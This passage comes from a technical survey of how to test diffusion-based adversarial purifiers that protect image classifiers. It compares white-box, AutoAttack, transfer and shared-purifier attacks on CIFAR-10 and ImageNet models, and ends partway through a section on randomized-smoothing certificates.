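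| Li and colleagues (2024), 200 steps and 20 runs | Exact | 45.83% |
| The same with 40 runs | Exact | 45.64% |
| The same with 400 steps | Exact | 46.16% |

The 71.29% and 51.13% figures are identical to those in the original papers for a WRN-70-16, so Li and colleagues probably quoted them instead of repeating the attacks. Small differences between those rows and the others could come from the choice of images. The BPDA row has the same clean accuracy (90.49%) as the last three rows and appears to come from the same set-up. That comparison alone shows a fall of about 36 points with no change to the defence.

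The third and fourth rows suggest that an exact gradient isn't enough for a strong attack. Chen's team used an exact gradient but measured slightly higher robustness than Lee and Kim, who used an approximate gradient with 200 steps and 20 runs. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker attack to too few steps or too few purifier runs.

DiffPure's 42.2% in Li and colleagues' main comparison comes from a different configuration, with five deterministic denoising steps instead of 100 random ones.

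### One purification or fifty

Du and colleagues repeated the test with a WRN-28-10 on 510 CIFAR-10 images, using 100 attack steps, 20 runs per gradient and exact gradients. After the attack finished, they saved each attacked image, purified it again once or 50 times, and classified it using the average of the classifier's outputs. The table covers two diffusion purifiers, DiffPure and one based on a discrete diffusion model.

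| Purifier and budget | Clean, 1 run | Clean, 50 runs | Robust, 1 run | Robust, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 8/255 maximum norm | 88.82% | 93.33% | 43.53% | 41.76% |
| Discrete, 8/255 maximum norm | 82.55% | 90.79% | 41.56% | 35.48% |
| DiffPure, 0.5 Euclidean norm | 90.79% | 94.62% | 70.00% | 77.65% |
| Discrete, 0.5 Euclidean norm | 82.74% | 89.81% | 64.71% | 68.23% |

Averaging 50 runs lowered robust accuracy under the maximum-norm attack and raised it under the weaker Euclidean one, because averaging strengthens whichever answer is more common. If the classifier gets an attacked image wrong in 70% of runs, it will almost always get it wrong after averaging. The same effect helps with images it usually gets right.

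Du and colleagues recommend many runs because the result of a single run is noisy. When they attacked the same 60 images three times, robust accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one scoring run and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50. But averaging the outputs also changes the defence. Most proposed purifiers process an image once, so the relevant number for them is the average accuracy of single runs. A tester can save the result of each of the 50 runs and calculate both that average and the accuracy of the combined answer. Comparing one model's single-run figure with another's 50-run figure could show a gap of six points even if the models were equally robust.

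Du and colleagues also attacked an energy-based purifier, which moves an image in 1,500 small, noisy steps towards what its network scores as natural. Its robust accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients. To make the attack work, they had to retrain the purifier with smooth activation functions, because the original's piecewise-linear ones have a second derivative of zero and gave the attacker almost no gradient.

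### What DiffAttack, DiffHammer and DiffBreak changed

Kang and colleagues designed DiffAttack to maximise both the classification loss and the difference between each partly denoised image and the equally noisy image produced while the purifier was adding noise. The second term gives the attacker a signal partway through the purifier, where the gradient from the classifier may have faded. Robust accuracy for DiffPure fell from 71.29% to 45.31% with a WRN-70-16, and from 70.64% to 46.88% with a WRN-28-10.

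Researchers disagree about how exact DiffAttack's gradient is. Kang and colleagues describe a segment-by-segment backward pass that follows the chain rule, much like checkpointing. Du and colleagues inspected the code and say it uses the adjoint method for DiffPure and approximates the gradient for discrete purifiers. When they rescored DiffAttack's images for DiffPure, robust accuracy was 55.49% with one purifier run and 61.57% with 50, compared with the published 46.88%. Part of the difference between 61.57% and the published figure therefore comes from the number of runs used in scoring.

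Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer* (2024), question the averaging in EOT. Suppose making a patch brighter fools the classifier in half of all purifier runs, and making it darker fools it in the other half. The average gradient is then close to zero, and the attack stalls even though either change would succeed half the time. DiffHammer estimates which runs share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. It saves time with an approximation, combining the gradients at the purifier's output and sending the result back through a single representative run. At a budget of 4/255, it reduced DiffPure's average robust accuracy to 66.62%, compared with 69.80% for PGD+EOT, and reached 90% of the best result in 26 iterations instead of 125.

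Wang and colleagues also measured how often attacked images fool the system when submitted repeatedly. At 8/255, 46.3% of images fooled the system protected by DiffPure on some runs but not on others. A single test run therefore overestimated, by 17.9 percentage points, the share of images that would survive ten submissions.

Kassis and colleagues think such refinements are unnecessary and even harmful. They argue that an accurate gradient already lets the attacker steer the denoising network into producing images that the classifier gets wrong. On this view, the purifier's output under attack is not an ordinary photograph. In their experiments, DiffAttack and DiffHammer did worse than standard attacks with corrected gradients, and robust accuracy fell below 17.19% after allowing for repeated submissions. They computed each gradient using up to 128 purifier runs in parallel. They also report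 almost zero accuracy under an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, but they contrast this attack with norm-bounded ones, so the figure shouldn't be compared with results at 8/255.

The dispute over refinements remains open. The safest course for a tester is to use PGD+EOT with exact gradients as the main attack and run the others as extra attempts on the same images.

### Why AutoAttack can mislead

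AutoAttack combines four attacks, including the query-based Square attack and a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It is the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers, partly because it needs no tuning. Li and colleagues compared it with PGD+EOT on DiffPure, giving both attacks full gradients and 20 purifier runs per gradient.

| Attack | Maximum norm | L1 norm | Euclidean norm |
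|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with EOT | 62.70% | 53.91% | 63.87% |
| PGD with EOT | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |

A tester who relied on AutoAttack would have overestimated maximum-norm robustness by 20 points. Lee and Kim had found a similar gap, 63.60% against 46.84%, with surrogate gradients. Li and colleagues suspect that AutoAttack's automatic step size causes the overestimate. AutoAttack shortens its steps when the loss stops improving, and with a random purifier the loss can appear to stall by chance.

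Other results suggest that this weakness is not inevitable. Du and colleagues measured 42.75% using AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD with exact gradients, almost the same as the 41.76% for ordinary PGD. Kassis and colleagues found that AutoAttack with corrected gradients was considerably stronger than earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers.

Which image an attack keeps may explain some of the disagreement. An attack designed for deterministic classifiers can stop as soon as the classifier makes one mistake. With a random purifier, that mistake may be due to chance, and the classifier may label the same image correctly on the next run. Du and colleagues instead kept the image with the highest loss. In an example they plot, the loss at the first mistake was much lower than the loss the attack reached later.

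High accuracy under a query attack doesn't prove that the white-box attack was strong enough either. Nie and colleagues ran Square separately and took DiffPure's high accuracy as a direct sign that hidden gradients weren't inflating its robustness. In Kang and colleagues' tests with a WRN-28-10, DiffPure passed this check, with 82.81% accuracy under Square and 70.64% under the white-box adjoint attack. The same purifier and classifier fell to 46.88% under DiffAttack, so a white-box attack can lower accuracy more than Square does and still be far too weak.

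### A new attack for every pair

The tester must compute new perturbations for every defended pair, because reusing old ones would only be a transfer attack.

Even a small mismatch can weaken an attack. Lee and Kim computed gradients with one diffusion sampler, then attacked the same purifier running a different sampler. In all four combinations of sampler and noise level, the mismatched attack left robust accuracy 1.7 to 3.4 points higher than the matched one.

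The attack settings may need to change too. If robust accuracy for a WideResNet stops falling at 200 steps and 20 purifier runs, a transformer behind the same purifier may need more of either. If its gradients vary more between runs, an average over 20 will still be mostly noise. If it is extremely confident, the usual cross-entropy loss may have gradients so small that rounding errors determine their signs. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images for a transformer can also break the attack if the code resizes them outside the differentiable computation, because the attack then loses its gradient. In each case, the weakened attack makes the transformer look better protected than it is.

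This argument is based on how gradient attacks work, since none of these studies directly tested whether attack settings carry over from convolutional networks to transformers. Li and colleagues showed that doubling the steps or runs didn't strengthen the attack on DiffPure, but they reported no such check for the vision transformer in their test of new classifiers. In that test, the transformer already had much lower robust accuracy than the WideResNet. If the attack on the transformer was also less complete, the true gap is even larger.

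Kang and colleagues reran Nie and colleagues' ImageNet test at 4/255 with a new attack, using all three classifiers. This is one of the few comparisons of the same purifier-classifier pairs under an old and a new attack.

| Classifier | Adjoint attack | DiffAttack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 28.13% | 12.80 points |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% | 31.25% | 13.14 points |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 43.18% | 32.81% | 10.37 points |

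The transformer moved from second place to first. It may really be harder to attack through this purifier, or DiffAttack may work less well on it, but the sample is probably too small to tell. Every DiffAttack result in this table is a multiple of 1/64, as are Kang and colleagues' six results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, which suggests that each test used only 64 images. If so, the transformer leads the WideResNet by one image.

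With exact gradients, Du and colleagues measured accuracies of 22% for the ResNet-50 and 34% for the WideResNet-50-2, using 100 ImageNet images, 50 attack steps and 50 scoring runs. These two convolutional networks were 12 points apart, compared with about three under each of the other attacks. Small samples could explain part of the wider gap, but a better attack needn't lower every model's accuracy by the same amount.

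Testers should therefore aim for attacks that are equally complete on every model, even if that takes different settings. Suppose the WideResNet has 45% robust accuracy after both 200 and 400 steps, while the transformer has 41% after 200 and 35% after 400. Using 200 steps for both would give an architecture gap of 4 points, when the real gap is at least 10.

### Checks to run on each model

| Check | What to change | Warning sign |
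|---|---|---|
| More steps | Double K, for example from 200 to 400 | The average loss is still rising |
| More purifier runs | Double N, for example from 20 to 40 | Robust accuracy falls |
| Restarts | Begin from several random perturbations | Different starts defeat different images |
| Another loss | Replace cross-entropy with the margin between the correct class and its closest rival | Robust accuracy falls |
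| Another step rule | Compare fixed and adaptive step sizes | One is much stronger than the other |
| Very large budget | Try 32/255 and 64/255 | Accuracy stays well above zero |

The large-budget check is the best test for a broken attack, since accuracy should be close to zero at 64/255. If a transformer keeps 30% accuracy at 64/255 while a ResNet falls to 1%, the tester should look for a fault in the transformer's gradient before crediting the purifier. But passing this check doesn't show that the attack is close to optimal at 8/255, because even a crude gradient may succeed with a large enough budget.

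Doubling the number of purifier runs has limits too. Li and colleagues saw no improvement from 20 to 40 runs, but Kassis and colleagues argue that small numbers of runs produce unreliable gradients, and they used up to 128. If an attack's progress looks erratic on a model, one trial with 100 or more runs on a few dozen images is worthwhile. The number of steps needed also varies. Du and colleagues show an image whose loss levelled off after about 20 steps, while Wang and colleagues' PGD attack on DiffPure needed 125 iterations to get within 90% of the best result.

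If the purifier is random and a tester purifies the image from each of ten attack restarts once, counting any error as a success, some successes will be accidents that would also happen on clean images. A better method is to choose the restart with the highest average loss over many purifier runs, then measure its success on new runs.

The gradient needs testing first. The tester can shorten the purifier until direct backpropagation fits in memory, fix the random noise, and compare the checkpointed gradient with the direct one. Repeating this for every protected model catches errors in resizing and normalisation as well as in the purifier.

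### What the attack costs

With 200 attack steps, 20 purifier runs per step and five denoising steps per run, the attack evaluates the denoising network 200 × 20 × 5 = 20,000 times per image. For 512 images, that is about 10 million evaluations, each with a backward pass. Attacking the original DiffPure, which uses 100 denoising steps, takes 400,000 evaluations per image and about 205 million in total.

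These totals are for one model, one norm and one repeat. Testing seven models in three norms with three repeats takes 63 attacks, or about 645 million evaluations even with the five-step purifier. Lee and Kim estimated that one experiment with 30 denoiser calls per purification takes almost ten days on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. If time is proportional to the number of calls, a five-step purifier takes about 1.7 days per attack, and the whole test takes about 105 days on one A100.

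A tester can reduce this in several ways without weakening the main result:

- Leave the norms that the claim doesn't name until last, and drop them if the money runs out.
- Run the convergence checks on a subset. Doubling the steps and, separately, the purifier runs on 64 images adds about 5 million evaluations per model, half the cost of the main attack. With so few images, changes in average loss are more informative than changes in accuracy.
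- Use a surrogate to find models that clearly fail. Du and colleagues needed about 4 minutes per image with a surrogate and 18 with exact gradients. If the surrogate already pushes a model below the promised level, the claim has failed.
- Stop attacking an image early, but only after the attack succeeds on many fresh purifier runs. Kassis and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 41 times from parallel purification combined with early stopping.

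Shortening the purifier is legitimate only if the deployed one is equally short, because otherwise the tester is measuring a different defence. Any model that appears to pass needs an attack that uses exact gradients computed for that purifier and classifier together, followed by convergence checks. The largest model, often a transformer, takes the most compute per step, so testers may be tempted to economise on it. If the attack uses too few steps or purifier runs, the model will appear more robust than it is.

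## Testing attacks that transfer between models and purifiers

A full white-box attack needs the weights of both the purifier and the classifier behind it. Many attackers have only a similar classifier, or the same purifier with a different classifier, and hope that a perturbation computed on what they have will also work on their target. Testers use transfer attacks to measure this threat and to find out whether organisations that share a purifier also share its weaknesses.

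### Why one undefended source is a weak test

Testers commonly compute perturbations on one undefended source model, often a ResNet-50, and send the same attacked images to many protected models. If all the protected models stay accurate, the purifier may not be the reason, because the perturbations might not have fooled them even without it.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a July 2026 study by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, shows how serious this problem can be. They attacked four undefended ImageNet classifiers at 16/255, using images that the classifiers labelled correctly before the attack. The table gives the share of attacked images that each classifier misclassified. OPS, an attack designed to transfer, transforms the input while searching for a perturbation.

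| Source and attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 100.0% | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50, OPS | 99.8% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B, OPS | 97.2% | 100.0% | 92.8% | 96.6% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-B, PGD | 79.0% | 68.0% | 71.4% | 95.6% |

PGD perturbations from the ResNet-50 always fooled the ResNet-50, but fooled the other three models only 6.2% of the time on average. A purifier that did nothing would therefore score about 94% when protecting those three. PGD perturbations from the adversarially trained Swin fooled the four undefended models 78.5% of the time on average, or 72.8% without the ordinary Swin-B, which has the same architecture as the source.

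Wang, Zheng and colleagues think adversarial training makes a model most sensitive to the parts of an image that show the subject, which other classifiers also rely on. An ordinary classifier's gradients are noisier and more specific to that classifier.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found the same tendency with more models. They computed perturbations on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. Their attack, MIG, averages gradients over copies of the image that range from black to full brightness. At 16/255, ordinary targets kept 32.88% accuracy when the source was ordinary and 26.58% when it was adversarially trained. This gap is much smaller than the one between the two PGD rows above. A ResNet-50 therefore seems to be a weak source partly because testers combine it with PGD,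 which transfers poorly. OPS perturbations from the same ResNet-50 fooled the other three models 71.9% of the time.

The source model mattered more when the target models were also adversarially trained. These targets kept 48.09% accuracy against attacks from ordinary sources but only 13.16% against attacks from adversarially trained ones. A tester whose protected models include adversarially trained networks, as in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, should therefore use at least one adversarially trained source.

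These results may not hold at smaller budgets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that a change of 16/255 can damage an image enough to confuse many models, even if they share no specific weakness. At 4/255, OPS perturbations from the ResNet-50 fooled the other three models 14.3% of the time. PGD perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary version 5.6% of the time. At the usual ImageNet budget, even a well-chosen undefended source model may produce an attack too weak to test a purifier.

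### A table of sources and protected models

The remedy is to test every protected model against attacks from several sources and, for each combination, to report the model's accuracy on the attacked images with and without the purifier. If a transformer is already 97% accurate without the purifier, the purifier can add at most three points, and we can learn almost nothing about protection from a result of 96% with it.

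| Source | Attacker that it represents |
|---|---|
| An ordinary convolutional network and an ordinary transformer | Someone with public models but no knowledge of the system |
| An adversarially trained classifier | The same person with a better choice of source |
| Each protected model without the purifier | Someone who knows the classifier but not the purifier |
| A protected model behind a different purifier | Someone who knows roughly how the purifier works |
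| A protected model behind the shared purifier | Someone who has the purifier and one of its classifiers |

The tester should run PGD and at least one attack designed to transfer on the undefended source models. The most useful summary is the share of images that are classified correctly after purification, among those that the perturbation makes the undefended model misclassify. As a control, the tester can also add each perturbation to a different image. If the perturbations cause almost as many errors on these images, the attack is mostly degrading the picture.

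Low undefended accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a meaningful test. Nie and colleagues computed AutoAttack perturbations on their classifiers alone, which reduced the undefended classifiers' accuracy to zero. When DiffPure purified the same images before classification, accuracy was much higher than under their white-box attack, which took the purifier into account.

Overlap between the source and target models' training data can also distort the results in the table. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) criticises most earlier transfer studies for this overlap, which an attacker with no knowledge of the target might not have. A tester should therefore record each source's training data. Overlap is realistic if the protected models are public ImageNet classifiers, but if a company trained them on private photographs, an ImageNet source that shares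 no data with them gives a fairer estimate.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues chose not to study transfer between adversarially trained classifiers and purifiers, so it is unclear how well perturbations from those classifiers survive purification.

### One surrogate attack against eight purifiers

If many organisations use the same purifier, an attack that survives it may threaten all of them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that an attack might also threaten organisations that use different purifiers. They placed eight purifiers in front of one undefended ResNet-50. Three used simple filtering or compression, and five used diffusion models.

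The attacker had no access to the eight systems, so they built a surrogate (a stand-in they could attack directly) from the same ResNet-50 and a lightweight diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. They ran PGD through this surrogate for 40 steps at 4/255, averaging the gradient over five purifier runs, and sent the resulting images unchanged to all eight systems. The attack took 2.3 minutes per image.

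The table gives the share of 500 images that each system got wrong.

| Purifier | No attack | Classifier-only PGD | PGD through the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Added noise and Gaussian filter | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
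| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The transferred attack's success rate ranged from 58.0% to 96.2%. The classifier-only attack hardly affected four of the diffusion purifiers, so a tester who used only that attack would have judged them almost perfect. DiffPure kept 36.4% accuracy against the transferred attack, which is lower than the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues had measured with a ResNet-50 under their white-box attack, although the two tests used different images.

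The published average success rate of 80.4% includes the undefended model. Without it, the average is 79.5%. The published figure also appears to count errors made before any attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues say that they used only images that every system classified correctly, but the mean filter, which involves no randomness, got 13.0% wrong without an attack. The most likely explanation is that only the undefended classifier had to be right. They define success as any wrong answer, so these errors would count. But they make little difference. Even if all of them remained errors under attack, the perturbations must have caused errors on an average of at least 78% of the images that the purified systems had classified correctly.

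An experiment with targeted attacks supports this. A targeted attack succeeds only if the system gives one particular wrong label, and an error the system would make without an attack would rarely match that label. At 16/255, the targeted attack through the surrogate succeeded 80.9% of the time on average across the eight purifiers.

The choice of surrogate mattered greatly. Perturbations made with the mean filter as the surrogate fooled the DiffPure system only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the diffusion surrogate. Averaging each gradient over more purifier runs also helped, raising success against DiffPure from 49.0% with one run to 63.6% with five and 67.4% with ten. A failed transfer attack may therefore just mean that the tester picked a weak surrogate or used too little compute.

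Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the transfer to sensitivities the purifiers share. To measure these, they added random noise to an image and labelled each colour value in each purifier's output +1 if it stayed sensitive to the noise, 0 if it hardly changed and −1 if it always moved the same way. They compared the purifiers' label maps using cosine similarity, and every pair scored above zero. However, two unrelated maps can also score above zero if the same label is common in both. For example, if 80% of the values in each map were +1 and 20% were −1, placed at random, the expected similarity would be 0.36. The transfer results are better evidence of a shared weakness than these scores.

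### Fixing the purifier and changing the classifier

In that experiment, Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 classifier in every system, including the surrogate, and varied the purifier. They computed the attack on f(g₁(x)) and tried it on f(g₂(x)). The weak results with the mean-filter surrogate show that sharing a classifier isn't enough for an attack to transfer, but the attack might still have failed against a different classifier.

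A cross-model claim needs the reverse experiment, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on f(g(x)) and tries it on h(g(x)):

1. Fix the purifier's weights and all its settings.
2. Choose one protected model as the source, and run the full white-box attack on the purifier and that model together.
3. Send the attacked images to every other protected model behind the same purifier, with new random noise in each run.
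4. Send the same images to every model without the purifier, and save the result for each image.
5. Repeat with each protected model as the source.

This also checks the white-box attacks, since a transferred perturbation shouldn't do more damage than a white-box attack on the same model. The tester should count an image as robust for a model only if that model withstands every perturbation in the table.

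Kang and colleagues ran part of this protocol in an appendix to their DiffAttack paper. They computed perturbations through DiffPure and a ResNet-50, then tested them on DiffPure with two other classifiers. The last column repeats their results for attacks computed separately for each classifier.

| Classifier behind DiffPure | Accuracy under the attack from the ResNet-50 pair | Accuracy under its own attack |
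|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.13% | 28.13% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 37.28% | 31.25% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 39.62% | 32.81% |

The transferred attack lowered accuracy by only six or seven points less than an attack computed for the model itself. Compared with the clean accuracies that Nie and colleagues had reported with DiffPure, it lowered each of these two models' accuracy by about 34 points, around five sixths of the drop from a direct attack. It transferred to the transformer almost as well as to the other convolutional network. The older adjoint attack transferred less well, leaving the two models with accuracies of 52.37% and 54.53%.

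The caption describes this as a CIFAR-10 experiment at 8/255, but both ResNet-50 figures exactly match the paper's ImageNet results at 4/255, so the caption is probably wrong. Kang and colleagues don't report how the undefended classifiers did on the same images. If the test used only 64 images, as some of their other results suggest, sampling error could explain the two-point difference between the WideResNet and the transformer, but not a loss of more than 30 points.

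Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, found much weaker transfer in a similar experiment. They attacked a ResNet-50 through a diffusion purifier at 16/255, then tested the images with a stronger setting of the purifier. The attack succeeded 88% of the time on the ResNet-50, but only 28% to 38% on four other residual networks. Perturbations computed without the purifier succeeded 35% of the time on the ResNet-50 and 17% to 26% on the others.

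Differences between the attacks may explain some of the disagreement. Xue and colleagues used ten steps and one purifier run per gradient, while Kang and colleagues used 100 steps and 20 runs. Xue and colleagues also don't report error rates for the purified models on clean images, so some of the 28% to 38% may be mistakes the models would make without an attack. None of their four target models was a transformer.

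Neither team computed attacks through each protected model in turn. The evidence so far indicates that an attack computed through one convolutional network can seriously degrade the performance of a transformer behind the same purifier. The teams did not test whether attacks computed through a transformer transfer equally well to a convolutional network.

### One perturbation that defeats every model

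For organisations that share a purifier, the worst case is a single image that defeats all their classifiers. The *simultaneous failure rate* is the share of test images for which a single permitted perturbation makes every protected model misclassify the image. With models f₁, …, fₘ behind purifier g, an image x with correct label y counts if a single perturbation δ within the budget gives fⱼ(g(x + δ)) ≠ y for every j.

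Another measure is the share of images on which every model withstands its own attack, where the attacker may use a different perturbation for each model. The two shares don't have to add up to 100%, because an image counts towards neither if one perturbation defeats a WideResNet and another defeats a transformer, but no perturbation defeats both.

Accuracies for individual models don't determine either measure. Li and colleagues measured 45.1% robust accuracy for a WideResNet and 28.9% for a vision transformer, both behind the shared ADBM purifier. If both models were tested on the same images, the share on which both withstand their own attacks could be anywhere from 0% to 28.9%. It would be 28.9% if the WideResNet withstood attacks on every image that the transformer did. It would be 0% if the two groups of images didn't overlap, which is possible because the two accuracies add up to less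 than 100%.

For m models with robust accuracies R₁, …, Rₘ, written as fractions, the share W on which all of them withstand their own attacks satisfies

max(0, R₁ + … + Rₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ W ≤ min(R₁, …, Rₘ).

The same two accuracies mean that both models fail under their own attacks on between 26.0% and 54.9% of images. The simultaneous failure rate can't exceed 54.9%, and it could be zero because the successful perturbations might always differ between the two models. A tester who has saved the result for each image can calculate W exactly for the attacks used, but needs another attack to find the simultaneous failure rate.

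The tester can get a first estimate from the source-by-target table by counting the images on which one transferred perturbation defeated every model. To search harder, the tester can attack all the models at once, adding up their losses at each step. The attack should give the most weight to models that are still correct, because otherwise it may keep increasing the loss of a model it has already fooled. Like any attack, this search gives only a lower bound on the failures.

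With a random purifier, the result also depends on how the organisations deploy it. Suppose an attacked image fools one model in 80% of runs and another in 50%. If each organisation runs its own copy of the purifier with independent noise, the image fools both models in 40% of cases. If a central service purifies the image once and sends the same output to both models, the share could be between 30% and 50%. A tester should copy the real system's arrangement and submit the image many times.

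### Training a purifier on many sources

Some developers try to stop transfer attacks by training the purifier on perturbations from many source models. In *MAPE*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a U-Net to estimate the perturbation and subtract it from the image. They used ten convolutional classifiers as source models, including a DenseNet, a MobileNetV2 and a WideResNet. For each small batch of training images, one of these classifiers supplied both the perturbations and the error signal.

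A scheduling rule favoured classifiers that differed more from the previous one and had appeared in fewer training batches. If the last batch used classifier i, the chance of choosing classifier j next was proportional to ln(1 + Wᵢⱼ) · (1 − mⱼ), where Wᵢⱼ is the distance between the two classifiers' output scores and mⱼ is the share of earlier batches that used j.

Training the purifier on this variety of sources improved accuracy. On Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Liu, Xie and colleagues protected a ResNet-34 and attacked it with PGD perturbations from a ShuffleNet that the purifier had never seen. Accuracy was 63.64% with a purifier trained on one source, 67.57% with ten sources in random order and 70.35% with the scheduling rule.

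They also tested the purifier on VGG-19, a convolutional network, and on a vision transformer, neither of which was used in training. The table gives accuracy on Mini-ImageNet under VNIM, an attack designed to transfer between models, at 8/255. The first number in each cell is accuracy without the purifier, and the second is accuracy with it.

| Source | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 | ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
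| ShuffleNet-V2 | 0.44% → 69.92% | 3.65% → 64.99% | 50.86% → 86.07% |
| ResNet-V2-50 | 0.88% → 72.58% | 10.63% → 67.15% | 60.38% → 87.43% |
| ViT-S/16 | 26.77% → 64.26% | Not tested | Not tested |

The transformer has the highest accuracy with the purifier, but it also classified more than half of the attacked images correctly without any defence. Against the ShuffleNet attack, the purifier added 35 points of accuracy for the transformer and 61 for VGG-19. In both cases it recovered about nine tenths of the accuracy the attack had removed, so the purifier transferred successfully to an unfamiliar architecture against this attack.

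The last row shows that the purifier was worse at removing perturbations from the transformer than those from the ShuffleNet, even though the transformer's did much less damage to the undefended ResNet-34. Liu, Xie and colleagues suggest that the purifier did worse because they trained it only on convolutional sources. A tester who used only convolutional sources would have missed this weakness.

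MAPE's results show protection only against transfer attacks. When the attacker trained a separate copy of the whole defence, with the same design but different starting weights, the protected ResNet-34 kept 51.29–63.62% accuracy. When the attacker had the actual purifier and classifier, many-step attacks reduced accuracy to 0.11–2.34%. Liu, Xie and colleagues acknowledge this failure, which they consider common among defences designed to stop attackers who lack access to the system.

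The failure matters more for a shared purifier than for a private one. Any organisation that uses MAPE has its weights, and could use them to compute attacks that nearly always succeed against its own classifier. Liu, Xie and colleagues didn't test whether such attacks also fool VGG-19 or the transformer behind the same purifier. Their high accuracies against attacks computed on undefended models don't show how well MAPE would protect one user from another.

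## What a certificate can show for every model

A failed attack on a defended pair doesn't rule out a better attack, but a certificate proves that no change to a given image below a certain size can alter the system's answer. Randomised smoothing can produce certificates for a denoiser in front of any classifier. The amount of protection it certifies varies from model to model and can be zero, so the fact that it applies to any classifier doesn't show that the denoiser protects them all.

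### How smoothing produces a guarantee

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the theorem behind the method. Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) added a denoiser in front of the classifier. The combined system classifies an image in three steps.

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
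2. Denoise and classify each copy.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

With σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the noise typically shifts a colour value by about 64 of the 255 levels.

To certify an image, the tester uses a small batch of copies, often 100, to guess the winning class. A second batch of 10,000 or 100,000 copies shows how often that class wins. From this count the tester calculates p, a lower bound on the class's true probability, usually with 99.9% confidence. If p is above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

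R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If p is one half or less, the procedure abstains and the image gets no certificate.

For example, if σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius R is 0.32. If p is 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

The proof works because a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by |δ|. If that distance is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the winning class can't lose many votes. Cohen and colleagues identified the worst possible classifier, which has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Even with that classifier, the winning class keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stays above one half as long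 as |δ| is less than R.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, a tester using σ = 0.25 can certify a radius of at most about 0.95 with 100,000 copies and 0.38 with 100.

### One theorem, a different radius for each model

The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, which can be a convolutional network, a transformer or a commercial service. It also allows the denoiser to be random. But it does not guarantee that every model is protected, because the certificate depends on p, which the tester has to measure for every classifier and every image. Suppose three classifiers share a denoiser with σ = 0.25, and their values of p for one image are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.45. The first has a radius of 0.32, the second has a radius of 0.06, and the third gets no certificate.

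The theorem guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. A classifier that labelled every image "cat" would have the largest possible radius even on pictures of dogs. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the vote is correct and the radius is at least a stated size. Certified accuracy applies to one combination of denoiser, classifier and noise level, so the tester has to measure it again if a vendor updates the classifier.

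### Early tests with several classifiers

Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers using the classifier each denoiser would protect and others without it. The table shows the best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

| Classifier | No denoiser | Denoiser trained without this classifier | Denoiser trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1% | 26% | 29% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 2% | 32% | 32% |
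| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4% | 31% | 33% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 20% | 41% |

Training without the protected classifier lowered certified accuracy by at most three points on ImageNet but by 21 on CIFAR-10. This may be because Salman and colleagues trained some CIFAR-10 denoisers from scratch on classifiers' outputs, but used classifiers only to fine-tune the ImageNet denoisers. Each figure in the table is the best result from several denoisers and settings, so the table doesn't show how one fixed purifier performs. The ImageNet denoisers had also learned from other ResNets, so they were tested on a classifier similar to those used in training.

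Salman and colleagues also placed denoisers in front of four commercial vision services, from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing what models they used. Certified accuracy improved for all four, but the test could not show which architectures a denoiser helps. It used only 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each, so at σ = 0.25 it could not have certified a radius above about 0.38.

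In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the custom denoisers with a publicly available diffusion model. They put the same model in front of a WRN-28-10 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, which allows a direct comparison of the two architecture families. The table gives certified accuracy with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies per image.

| Classifier | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
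|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 83.8% | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% |
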